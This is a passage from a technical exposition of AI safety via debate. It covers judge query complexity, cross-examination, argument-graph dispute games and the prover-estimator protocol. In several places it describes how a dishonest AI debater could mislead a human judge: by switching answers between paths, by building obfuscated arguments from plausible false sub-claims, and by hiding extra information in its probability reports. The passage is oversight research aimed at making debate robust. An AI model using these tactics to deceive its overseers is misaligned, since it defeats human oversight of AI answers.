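Halving works here because the counts for the two halves add up to the total. Irving and colleagues suggest a similar method for other questions that draw on many pieces of evidence. One debater summarises the evidence, and the other challenges some part of the summary until the dispute comes down to a single consideration. The researchers are unsure whether this gives the right result when the considerations combine in a more complicated way than addition.

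### What happens when a debater slips

The final check shows only that 1 is not prime. To conclude that Alice's total was wrong, the judge must also assume that she would have avoided this position if she could. Whoever wins, the judge is relying on the loser having argued as well as possible. If Alice wins, for example, the judge is assuming that Bob would have found any error in her answer.

One mistake by either debater can reverse the result. In the table, Alice's count for the upper half of the full range is 38,635, which is correct. If Bob had challenged that half at the first stage, Alice could have told the truth from then on and won with a false total. If Bob chose a half at random each time, he would reach the false claim in only about one debate in a million. Alice could also give the right total, then miscount one half and lose when Bob challenges it. Bowers and colleagues call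 a move that throws away a win a blunder, and they ignore blunders when working out who wins from a position. A judge watching one debate can't ignore them, because that debate may contain one.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debate as a zero-sum game in which both debaters know the facts and see every argument. In such a game, every pair of optimal strategies gives the same expected result, so if neither debater makes a mistake, the judge doesn't need to know why Bob raised one winning objection instead of another.

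Optimal play does not guarantee a true answer if the debate is too short. Kovařík and Carey describe one model in which debaters reveal facts one at a time, and the judge rewards the answer closest to its own final estimate. They prove that optimal answers are true when the question depends on no more facts than each debater can reveal. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of ten switches are on, and each debater can reveal only three. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, then after the debaters reveal six, the chance of an odd number is still exactly one half. Both debaters therefore do best by answering "50%", even though they know the truth.

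Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward a debater for admitting that a question can't be settled in the time available, if the debater can defend that claim. Suppose the limit is 100 statements and Alice says the dispute would take longer. The debaters then debate the question, with Alice trying to delay defeat. If Bob wins within the limit, he has shown that the question could be settled in time; otherwise Alice has justified her answer, again assuming that both played well.

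Real systems will play imperfectly. Irving and colleagues hope that near-optimal debaters will sometimes miss arguments but will not try to mislead the judge. They describe this hope as far from a solid argument.

### Contradictions that one path hides

A debate tree can also make a dishonest case look better than the argument graph would. For example, a lawyer might say the client wasn't there if the prosecution brings up the neighbour who saw the client, but plead self-defence if it brings up the injuries. Each plea may be convincing alone. The judge hears only one of them on any single path, so never sees the contradiction, and the claim of innocence can win on every path. In the argument graph, the two pleas could not be accepted together.

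An experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests how much a liar gains from being free to change its answer during a debate. Two programs debated which digit a hidden image showed by revealing a few of its pixels to a third program acting as judge. One debater argued for the true digit, and the other tried to get the judge to choose any wrong one. With six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but 74.4% if the liar could change its answer to suit the pixels already revealed. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. The test was small and involved no human judges or arguments in language, but it supports making debaters commit to an answer before the debate.

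Naming a digit is a simple commitment. The lawyer committed to "innocent" from the start but could still choose a different plea on each path. The other side can expose that kind of inconsistency only if it can return to an earlier point and raise a second objection while the first answer still stands.

### Disputes that go back

Dunne and Bench-Capon (2001), in *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes*, analyse a game with this feature. It is the kind of game described earlier, in which a defender and a challenger dispute whether an argument is credulously accepted. Each normally attacks the other's latest argument, but both can also go back:

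- A challenger with no attack left on the current line can return to an earlier argument and attack it in a new way. The defender remains committed to everything said so far.
- A defender with no answer left can withdraw everything except the original argument and start again. The set of arguments that failed goes on record, and the defender can't use it again, even as part of a larger set.

One of their examples uses the standard translation of a formula with four clauses: "y or z", "y or not z", "not y or z" and "not y or not z". No assignment satisfies all four. The defender tries four times to support φ, the claim that the formula is true.

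| Attempt | Literals the defender has used | Clause the defender cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y, z | not y or not z |
| 2 | z | y or not z |
| 3 | y | not y or z |
| 4 | none | y or z |

In the second attempt, the defender can't answer "y or not z" with "not z", because that contradicts z, or with "y", because y and z have already failed together. By the fourth attempt, y and z have each failed alone, so the defender has no answer to the first objection. The dispute takes 15 moves on a graph of nine arguments.

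Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that, in this game, all completed disputes over the same argument have the same winner, however badly the players choose among their legal moves. In another of their examples, a poor answer makes the defender start again and lengthens the dispute from four moves to eight, but the defender still wins. The judge can therefore trust the result without assuming that either side was skilful.

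The burden on the judge is the length of the record. Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that if the smallest admissible set containing the argument has r other members, the shortest successful defence takes 2r moves, and a defender who knows that set can always finish in that many. In the three-clause formula used earlier, {φ, y₁, ¬y₂} is a smallest such set, so four moves are enough.

On some graphs, even the shortest successful challenge takes exponentially many moves. *Formal Properties of Argumentation and Negotiation Frameworks* (Dunne, 2009) reprints the 2003 journal version, which contains the same result. The proof converts the record of a successful challenge into a logical proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the logical proof has at most 2n + m more lines than the dispute has moves. The logical proof never uses the cut rule, which lets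 a proof establish an intermediate result once and then rely on it. Urquhart had already shown that some formulas require exponentially long proofs without this rule, so disputes about them must be exponentially long too.

Unlike most hardness results about argument graphs, this one does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, but it applies only to this set of rules. Letting the defender withdraw only part of a position would shorten disputes by no more than a polynomial factor. Dunne and Bench-Capon leave open which other changes would shorten them more, though they doubt that any reasonable rules could keep every dispute to polynomial length, because that would imply NP = coNP.

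A debate that shows the judge one line of argument can settle the same question in two statements. The defender names a complete set of arguments containing φ, and the challenger points out a conflict within the set or an attack that the set does not answer, which the judge then checks. If φ is not credulously accepted, every set the defender could name has such a flaw, so a challenger who plays well always wins. But the judge has seen only one set fail. The judge's only evidence that no other set would have worked is that the defender wanted to win and chose this one. That is weak evidence if finding a better set was beyond the defender's ability.

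## How little of a debate the judge has to check

In the two-statement debate about φ, the defender writes out a whole position and the judge looks only at the part the challenger picks. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how little a judge can read in debates generally. Its measure, Debate Query Complexity (DQC), is the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide correctly. For many questions that take billions of steps to compute, the DQC is a few dozen bits.

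### The rules of the game

Alice and Bob debate the value of a fixed function f, which maps an n-bit input x to 0 or 1. Alice argues that the answer is 0, and Bob argues that it is 1. Both can see all of x. They take turns writing one bit each, for a fixed number of rounds k.

The judge starts with neither the input nor the transcript and asks for single bits of either. Each reply can affect which bit the judge asks for next. After at most ℓ queries, the judge must announce 0 or 1. A judging procedure works for f if the debater who is right can always force the right verdict. If α stands for Alice's bits and β for Bob's, this means:

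- When f(x) = 0, ∃α₁ ∀β₁ … ∃αₖ ∀βₖ: the judge announces 0.
- When f(x) = 1, ∀α₁ ∃β₁ … ∀αₖ ∃βₖ: the judge announces 1.

DQC(f) is the smallest ℓ for which such a procedure exists. The definition puts no limit on k, so a long transcript does not increase DQC(f) as long as the judge reads little of it.

If f depends on all n input bits, the judge must be allowed more than log n queries (all logarithms here are to base 2). The judge has one possible first query, two possible second queries (one for each reply to the first), four possible third queries, and so on, which makes at most 2^ℓ − 1 different bits that it could ever read with ℓ queries. If some input bit is not among them, two inputs that differ only in that bit give the debaters exactly the same game. The same side can then force a win on both inputs, so f has the same value on both. Since f depends on every input bit, the judge must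 be able to reach all n of them. Therefore 2^ℓ − 1 ≥ n, and ℓ is greater than log n. For an input of a million bits, the judge needs at least 20 queries.

### Two ways through a circuit

The upper bounds come from circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a simple function, such as "and" or "or", of two earlier values. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

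In the first method, the debaters trace a path down the circuit from the output to one input bit. Suppose f is "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₃ or x₄)" and the input is 0, 0, 1, 0. Alice says that the output is 0. An "and" gate gives 0 only if one of its inputs is 0, so she has to point to such an input, and she picks "x₁ or x₂". Bob has to claim that this gate gives 1, so he must point to one of its inputs that is 1. Both are 0, so he loses whichever he picks. The judge reads Alice's pointer, Bob's pointer and the input bit they lead to. In general, the judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit and one input bit, so DQC(f) ≤ depth + 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted this method from a game that Karchmer and Wigderson used to study circuit depth.

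This is a single-path protocol, like the halving debate about primes, and it works well for shallow circuits. But a computation of a million steps, each depending on the result of the last, has a depth of about a million.

Cross-examination avoids this problem:

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob points to one gate. He claims either that its value does not follow from its two inputs, or that it is the output gate and Alice has written 1 there, which would concede the debate.
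3. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs. If Bob's complaint is correct, he wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the right answer is 0, Alice can write the true values, and Bob has no error to point to. If the right answer is 1 and Alice writes 0 at the output, at least one of her values is false. The first false value in the order of computation has true inputs, so it does not follow from them, and Bob can point to it.

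A pointer to one of m gates takes log m bits, rounded up, so DQC(f) ≤ log(size) + 3. For a circuit of a billion gates, the pointer takes 30 bits and the judge reads 33 bits in total.

### Ten switches again

In Kovařík and Carey's example, a judge must decide whether an odd number of ten switches are on. If each debater can reveal only three switches, both answers remain equally likely to the judge. With cross-examination, the judge can settle the question by reading seven bits.

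Suppose Alice falsely claims that the number is even. After each switch from the second onwards, she must write whether the count so far is odd or even.

| Switch | Position | True count so far | Alice's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | | |
| 2 | off | odd | odd |
| 3 | on | even | even |
| 4 | on | odd | odd |
| 5 | off | odd | odd |
| 6 | on | even | even |
| 7 | off | even | odd |
| 8 | off | even | odd |
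| 9 | on | odd | even |
| 10 | off | odd | even |

Bob points to switch 7. The judge reads his four-bit pointer, Alice's entries for switches 6 and 7, and the position of switch 7. Switch 7 is off, so the count cannot change from even to odd there, and Bob wins. Alice's last three entries follow correctly from the ones before them, so Bob would have lost if he had pointed to any of those.

With a million switches, the judge would read at most 23 bits, and the lower bound shows that no debate could reduce this below 20.

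### Everything in writing

In both kinds of debate, the judge checks one small step at the end. In a single-path debate, Alice makes each claim after hearing Bob's latest choice, and she never has to say what she would have claimed on the other paths. In cross-examination, she commits to the entire computation before Bob chooses. A lawyer in a single-path debate could therefore plead absence on one path and self-defence on another, but in cross-examination both pleas would be in the same transcript and the prosecution could point to the contradiction.

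But cross-examination requires a much longer transcript. In the halving debate about an algorithm with 40 bits of memory, Alice writes 40 halfway states, or 1,600 bits. For Bob to cross-examine her on the same computation, she would have to write out about a trillion steps.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets out both protocols and credits Barnes and Christiano with introducing cross-examination. The paper defines cross-examination more broadly, as the right to question independent copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. The copies must give consistent answers, which makes lying harder. With a language model, questioning a copy only requires asking the same model again with the earlier messages removed. The protocol with a fully written transcript needs no copies because Alice cannot change her answers once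 she has written them.

### PSPACE with advice

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues identifies the questions that a judge can decide with O(log n) queries, meaning at most a constant multiple of log n. They are exactly those in the class PSPACE/poly:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

PSPACE/poly contains the questions that a computer can decide with polynomial memory and a polynomial-length advice string, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. Advice is needed because DQC treats each input length as a separate function with its own judging procedure. For instance, if the right answer depends only on the input's length, the answer can be built into the judging procedure and the judge needs no queries, even if no algorithm could compute it.

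The proof that everything in PSPACE/poly needs only O(log n) queries combines the two kinds of debate. Irving and colleagues' theorem gives a debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge, such as the halving debate. This judge may have to read the whole transcript, but a circuit of polynomial size m can compute the judge's verdict. So after the debate, Alice writes out every gate of that circuit, and Bob points to one. A new judge checks only that gate, which takes log m + 3 queries. If m is n³, this is 3 log n + 3.

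For the other direction, suppose a judge makes at most a·log n queries, for some constant a. Across all possible replies, there are fewer than nᵃ different bits the judge might query. A table can therefore list the judge's next query after every possible series of replies, along with the final verdicts, in polynomial length. This table can serve as the advice.

The debate itself might still be exponentially long, so the proof also shortens it by removing every round in which the judge reads neither bit. Later statements may depend on what the debaters wrote in those rounds, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the honest debater imagine that the opponent made some arbitrary move in each missing round, and continue as if that had happened. The honest debater's strategy wins against every move, so it also wins against the imagined ones. At most nᵃ rounds remain, and a computer with polynomial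 memory can then work out who wins, as in any debate of polynomial length.

Repeating the trick doesn't keep reducing the number of queries, because a judge who makes ℓ queries may need a circuit of about 2^ℓ gates, and cross-examining that circuit takes ℓ + 3 queries.

For an input of a million bits, 20 queries is the lower bound, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that around 20 are enough however complex the problem. If the judge's circuit has n² gates, where n is the input length, their construction uses 43 queries. If it has n³ gates, it uses 63, which is still very few out of a million bits. Outside PSPACE/poly the number can be far higher. Almost all functions of 100 bits need more than 90 queries, because there are far more such functions than judging procedures with 90 queries or fewer, though the functions that people want to compute are not typical.

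Nobody knows how to prove that a practical problem needs many more than log n queries. If a problem in NP needed at least log n + 6 queries, it would need circuits of at least 8n gates, because a smaller circuit would allow cross-examination with fewer queries. The best lower bound on circuit size that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem is about 5n. Improving that bound has been an open problem for decades, so finding the exact minimum a judge must read may be just as difficult.

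### Judges who toss coins

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge saves few queries by choosing at random where to look. If f depends on all n input bits, a judge who may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 queries. For a million input bits, random choice lowers the bound only from 20 queries to 17.

For each input bit, the proof uses two inputs that differ only in that bit and have different answers. If Alice plays as she honestly would on the input whose answer is 0, and Bob plays as he honestly would on the other, the resulting transcript could have come from either input, with one debater honest each time. A judge who doesn't read that bit must give the same verdict on both inputs, and so is wrong on one of them. With fewer than log n − 3 queries, any fixed procedure can reach fewer than an eighth of the input bits, so it errs on at least 7/16 of these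 cases. Choosing at random between such procedures cannot bring the average error rate below that.

This is compatible with a much older theorem that seems to contradict it. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved that a randomised judge can decide any question in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the input. They count only the bits the judge reads from the debate, whereas DQC also counts those read from the input. Their measure suits a short question with a long debate, and DQC suits an input too long to read, such as a large codebase.

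Their method also requires the debaters to encode their statements so that a single lie affects many places and a random check is likely to find it. It is hard to imagine how to encode ordinary-language arguments this way. The method builds on the PCP theorem, a result about proofs that a verifier can check by reading a few random bits. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that this theorem no longer holds if the computation includes calls to a black box, such as a person's opinion. Cross-examination still works in that case because the judge can consult the black box about the one disputed step.

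### Graphs with cycles: one set and one defect

All the acceptance problems discussed so far are in PSPACE when the graph is given, so by the theorem a judge can decide them with O(log n) queries. But the general construction ends in an objection to one gate of a circuit, which would mean little to a person. We can get more natural debates directly from the definitions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not discuss argument graphs, so we derived the games below ourselves, and they are not a published result.

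To argue that X is credulously accepted under the preferred rule, a proponent can use the same two-statement debate as for φ, with a list of defenders added:

1. The proponent writes a set S by marking each argument as in or not in S. For every argument that attacks a member of S, the proponent also names a defender, which should be a member of S that attacks it back.
2. The opponent names one defect.
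3. The judge checks that defect. If it is real, the opponent wins. Otherwise the proponent wins.

| Defect | What the judge looks up |
|---|---|
| X is missing | whether X is in S |
| b attacks c inside the set | whether b is in S, whether c is in S, whether b attacks c |
| Nothing answers c's attack on b | whether b is in S, whether c attacks b, which defender the proponent named against c, whether that defender is in S, whether it attacks c |

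The list of defenders keeps the last check short, because without it the judge would have to check every member of S to confirm that none attacks c.

The list does not change who can force a win. A proponent who has an admissible set containing X can name correct defenders. If a set leaves some attack unanswered, any defender the proponent named against that attack must be wrong, and the opponent can point this out.

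In the parcel dispute, a proponent of Clara's testimony (C) might write {A, C, D}. The gate log (A) answers the rota (B), and Dov's evidence (D) answers Emil's (E), so the set answers every attack from outside. But C attacks D within the set. Once the opponent names that pair, the judge can reject the set with three lookups. A proponent of D can write {B, D}, naming B as the defender against both A and C, and no complaint will succeed.

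With 1,000 arguments, each name takes ten bits. In the longest check, the judge reads 36 bits: two for the kind of defect, 20 for the names of b and c, ten for the name of the defender and four for the yes-or-no lookups. The graph has a million possible attacks, and whether X is accepted can depend on any one of them, so the general lower bound of 20 bits applies here too.

### Every preferred extension in two sets

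Under the preferred rule, a judge who checks a counterexample to skeptical acceptance must make sure that the set cannot grow, which is itself a hard problem. A debate can avoid that check by using the condition mentioned at the start, when the classes first came up: X is in every preferred extension exactly when, for every admissible set S, some admissible set T includes S and contains X. Thimm, Cerutti and Vallati (2021), in *Skeptical Reasoning with Preferred Semantics in Abstract Argumentation without Computing Preferred Extensions*, state this as a theorem. The proof is short:

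- Suppose X is in every preferred extension, and let S be any admissible set. Dung showed that S lies inside some preferred extension. That extension is admissible and contains X, so it can serve as T.
- Suppose every admissible set has such a T, and let E be any preferred extension. E is admissible, so some admissible T includes E and contains X. But E cannot grow and stay admissible, so T is E itself, and E contains X.

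The condition has the form of a challenge and a reply, so it gives a game directly:

1. The opponent writes an admissible set S, with defenders, and claims that no admissible set containing X includes it.
2. The proponent either names a defect in S, and the judge checks it, or writes an admissible set T, with defenders, that includes S and contains X.
3. If the proponent wrote T, the opponent names a defect in it. The defect may be an internal attack, an unanswered attack, the absence of X, or a member of S that is missing from T. The judge checks only that.

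If X is skeptically accepted, the proponent wins, because either S has a defect or the proponent can extend it to a suitable T. If X is not skeptically accepted, the opponent can write a preferred extension that lacks X. That extension has no defect, and any T the proponent offers must have one. Every check takes at most five lookups, as before, and the new complaint about a missing member of S takes two.

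In the parcel dispute, suppose the proponent says that every preferred extension contains D. The opponent writes {A}. The proponent must add D to this set, along with an argument that attacks C, because C attacks D. Only B and E attack C, but B conflicts with A and E conflicts with D, so the opponent can point to a defect in any set the proponent writes.

The judge never has to decide whether {A} can grow, because the proponent would have shown how if it could grow to include D. With 1,000 arguments, the judge reads at most 37 bits, only one more than for credulous acceptance, even though the question being debated is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy and credulous acceptance is at the first. The extra bit shows whether the proponent attacked S or wrote T.

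The grounded rule shows the difference between reading and computing even more clearly, because acceptance under it is the easiest of the three problems to compute but requires the judge to read the most. To prove that X is in the grounded extension, the proponent can list the accepted arguments with the round in which the procedure accepts each, and name, for every attacker, a defender accepted in an earlier round. The opponent can then point to one attack that has no such defender. The judge has to compare two round numbers, so the longest check takes 53 bits in this format, though a better format might require less reading.

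Dunne and Bench-Capon expected any dialogue game for skeptical acceptance to produce exponentially long records, but they wanted a record that would justify the verdict by itself. Here the two sets and their defenders take about 22,000 bits, because the record shows only that the proponent could extend one particular set. To conclude that every admissible set can be extended, the judge must trust the opponent to have chosen the one that is hardest to extend.

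Avoiding the check for maximal sets also helps programs that evaluate the graph without a debate. Thimm, Cerutti and Vallati built a solver, Fudge, that looks for an admissible set in conflict with X's defence and then tries to extend it to contain X. On 350 competition graphs from 2017, Fudge timed out on 21, while µ-toksia, the winner of the 2019 competition, timed out on 46. On 252 random graphs generated to be hard, Fudge timed out on 71 and µ-toksia on 103. Both programs used the same satisfiability solver, so the gain came mainly from the different queries Fudge sent to it.

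### What a count of bits leaves out

In the billion-gate debate, the judge needs to read only 33 bits, but Alice still has to write a billion, and they must be stored so that she can't change an entry after Bob has pointed to it. Long transcripts can be a problem with randomised judges too. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* shortens the transcripts in Condon and colleagues' method to a length nearly proportional to the size of the original judge's circuit, but that circuit may still be enormous.

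A long transcript can also influence a judge who is free to read it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a version of cross-examination in which Alice reports probabilities and wins if they are accurate enough. She can shift each report slightly without losing, which lets her pass the judge information unrelated to the question. The amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A judge who read only 33 bits could learn at most 33 bits this way, so reading little gives some protection, but Holland and colleagues count everything the judge could see, whether or not the judge reads it.

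DQC also ignores the debaters' effort, since it assumes that they can find any set or error that exists.

For a human judge, the most important thing the bit count omits is how much work each bit takes. In the billion-gate debate, 30 of the 33 bits only give an address, which a person could follow with one click, and the other three are ones and zeros that are easy to check. But theoretical work on debate treats a human judgment as a black box that returns one bit, as Li, Xun and colleagues note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). One judgment in their main example is whether a published paper is correct and supports a certain claim, which could take an expert days.

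In the games on argument graphs, looking up whether an argument is in a set requires no judgment, but deciding whether one argument attacks another may require a lot. If we take the graph to be the set of rulings the judge would give if asked, and assume that the debaters predict those rulings well, the judge has to rule on at most two attacks out of a million.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras count human judgments instead of bits. In cross-examination with a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question, one judgment is enough, however long the computation. People are less consistent, so the researchers also give a protocol in which Alice predicts how likely a person is to answer yes at each step. For example, she might say that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a study of caffeine and learning. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls people.

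The number of people polled does not grow with the length of the computation, but it can still be very large. The protocol's formula gives about 20 million answers even when a small error in the judgments changes the final result by no more than the size of that error. A sharper analysis might reduce this number, but it would still be large because the judge has to estimate a probability to within a fraction of one per cent.

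Consistent mistakes are a more serious problem because polling more people does not remove them. Suppose a judge is wrong about one step in a million. An honest computation of a billion steps then contains about a thousand steps that the judge would wrongly reject, and a dishonest Bob who can predict the judge needs to find only one. If one check decides the debate, the judge's average accuracy matters less than accuracy on the step Bob would choose. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some questions.

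## Whether the debaters can afford the search the judge is spared

In the billion-gate debate, the judge reads 33 bits, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that this number grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size. But Bob has to find a wrong value among a billion, and the theorems about debate assume that he can. Whether real AI systems could do the same is the main dispute over protocols that show the judge a small part of an argument, because a false claim wins if nobody can find the error.

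### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested the debate game with human debaters and judges. They changed the rules to deal with evasive answers, ambiguous wording and several other tricks, but found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, a few steps are false, but neither debater knows which, and the argument is too large for random checks to find them. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

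Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Suppose Alice says that it is prime. Bob can quickly show that it isn't by running a primality test, but the test doesn't find the factors. Alice then argues that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these claims is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could keep halving the range until he had factored the number, but no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

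The smaller factor could be almost anywhere below 2¹⁰²⁴, so the debate needs about 1,024 halvings to reach a single number. If Bob guesses at each stage, his chance of ending at the factor is about one in 10³⁰⁸. Bob could win the earlier debate about primes below a million because he could count the primes in each half himself.

The judge can't settle the matter by asking for Bob's argument instead. If Bob presents a proof that the primality test works, Alice can reply that the proof must contain a mistake, though she doesn't know where. Any step the judge checks will be correct if it comes from Bob's proof and almost certainly correct if it comes from Alice's argument.

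Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a debate. Bob might persuade the judge that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one means little, whereas a mistake in a short proof would be easy to spot. Their worry comes from the physics questions they were studying, such as one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every one of these questions, and the arguments looked no different from honest ones.

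In one proposed strategy, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is substantial enough to support the answer, probably true if the answer is right, and about equally likely to be true or false if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts it, argues that the answer follows, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has a collection of plausible false claims to build on, without having had to work out which claims are false.

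Honest arguments can be just as long and just as dependent on every step. Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of one honest physics argument and already had about 30 claims. They also found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a final claim to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably asking too much. If an argument needs 100 independent steps, then even if each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

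### Why optimal play fails

When an argument is obfuscated, Bob may play as well as any feasible computation allows and still miss the error. His defeat is then not evidence that Alice was right, but a judge who sees only one path has to treat it as evidence.

In complexity terms, debate can do much less when the debaters have limited computing power. Irving and colleagues' theorem covers everything in PSPACE, and Barnes and Christiano extended it with cross-examination to NEXP, which contains problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. Both results need debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems for which one party can write out a polynomial-length proof and a randomised checker can verify it in polynomial time.

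They had never expected debaters to have unlimited computing power. They hoped that a trained system would have compact concepts that let it solve problems whose human-readable arguments are enormous, and that it could spell out whichever part of the argument the judge needed to see. But a physicist who knows an answer from long experience may be no better than anyone else at finding the false line in an unfamiliar 500-line argument against it, because the concepts that produced the answer need not match the structure of the argument.

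Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can rely on an argument if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would defeat it. Replies to them have pursued both possibilities.

### Writing the whole argument out

Cross-examination takes the first route, because Alice has to write out the whole computation in steps that a person could judge. In the version that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs at most about T log T steps to win a debate about a T-step computation, even against an opponent with unlimited time.

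This resolves the RSA example. To show that the number has no factors, Alice would have to write out a check of every candidate, which is impossible, but Bob's primality test takes few enough steps to write out in full. More generally, obfuscation fails because Bob can compare each step with what the judge would say.

The method works only if somebody can write the argument out. Suppose Alice supports her answer with q sub-claims, supports each of those with q more, and continues to depth d. The argument then ends in qᵈ claims. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgment on such an argument but still takes time of order qᵈ. With 99 sub-claims per step and five levels, qᵈ is 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion.

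*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why arguments may get this long even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. A person could imitate any step the system takes, but might need a great many steps to do it. If the system solves a problem in a million steps and each expands into a million that a person could judge, the full transcript has 10¹² steps. Having Alice write only her own million steps and expanding only the one Bob picks would reduce the total to two million, but Alice can defeat this by including answers to questions that neither debater can solve. If one of those answers is wrong, Bob doesn't know which step to pick and has to expand them all.

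The same post considers letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of question she claims to have solved. In the RSA case, Bob could choose two large primes, multiply them, and show the product to a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. If the copy says that an interval contains no factor when one of Bob's primes is in it, Bob has caught a lie.

This depends on Bob being able to plant a solution in a problem that looks like the real one, which he sometimes can't do. If the question is whether some input makes a cryptographic hash function give one fixed output, finding such an input is infeasible, so Bob has nothing to plant. If the output can differ between problems, he can choose an input and compute the output from it. One reader objected that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that Bob would need a way to show that the planted problem is about as hard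 as the real one, and that nobody had found a good formal version of this condition.

### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take the second route and require robust arguments. The protocol dates from 2025, but the version of July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem. It no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that an estimate is wrong:

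1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the current claim into q sub-claims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for all the combinations of true and false sub-claims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the current claim would be true. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
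5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. At the last level, a human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice offers 100 sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 1% chance of being it. Alice must now name a sub-claim for which that estimate is badly wrong, which she can't do without knowing where the flaw is. Whichever she picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point, and she earns almost nothing. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his error shrinks to about 0.01 percentage points.

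The same tactic can defeat a true argument. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true and Alice knows it. Bob can still say that exactly one is false, which would make her conclusion false. Each of his estimates is again off by only one percentage point. The protocol therefore needs a condition called ρ-stability: if each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated. An argument that needs all 100 of its sub-claims has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be false.

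In the earlier version, this definition mistakenly used the probability of each sub-claim given the others instead of its overall probability. Three of the researchers, Chen, Li and Xun, found and corrected the error.

Rewards grow by a factor of ρ from one level to the next, so that an honest Alice who catches Bob late in the debate gains more than she has lost by then. The main theorem has two halves:

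- If Alice can solve every sub-claim and her decomposition is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly.

Lying therefore reduces Alice's expected reward. Stability is needed only to ensure that a true answer wins. Without it, an honest Bob can still defeat a false answer, but a true answer may lose too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true answers from false ones when the argument is unstable.

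The guarantee holds only on average over a range of questions, so Alice may lie successfully on a particular one. It also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then finds a good response to it, which would mean training Bob more often than Alice. For Alice to be right more than 95% of the time with ρ = 4 and d = 5, the corollary about training requires that no more than about one question in 400,000 lack a stable decomposition, and that no more than the same share have sub-claims she can't solve.

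The amount of computation Bob needs is another difficulty. It includes a factor of 2^(3q), because he has to assign probabilities to all 2^q combinations of the q sub-claims. This factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims, a billion for ten, and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99. The theorem also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it on a hard question, and training would have to find such a Bob another way.

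### Measuring how fragile a conclusion is

Li and colleagues propose a protocol that covers the same class of problems with stronger guarantees. It relies on fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the theory of how many inputs an algorithm must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this measure is the same quantity as ρ in the stability condition.

In Li and colleagues' example, Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Each sub-claim concerns one paper, and the conclusion is the majority vote. Suppose she says two thirds of the papers support the assumption. If her conclusion is false, she must have wrongly counted at least one sixth of all the papers as supporting it. Bob can pick a paper at random from her two thirds, and his chance of hitting a false claim is at least 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4, which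 gives ρ = 4.

Suppose Alice says 50 of 99 papers are in support. One false claim among the 50 would reverse the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

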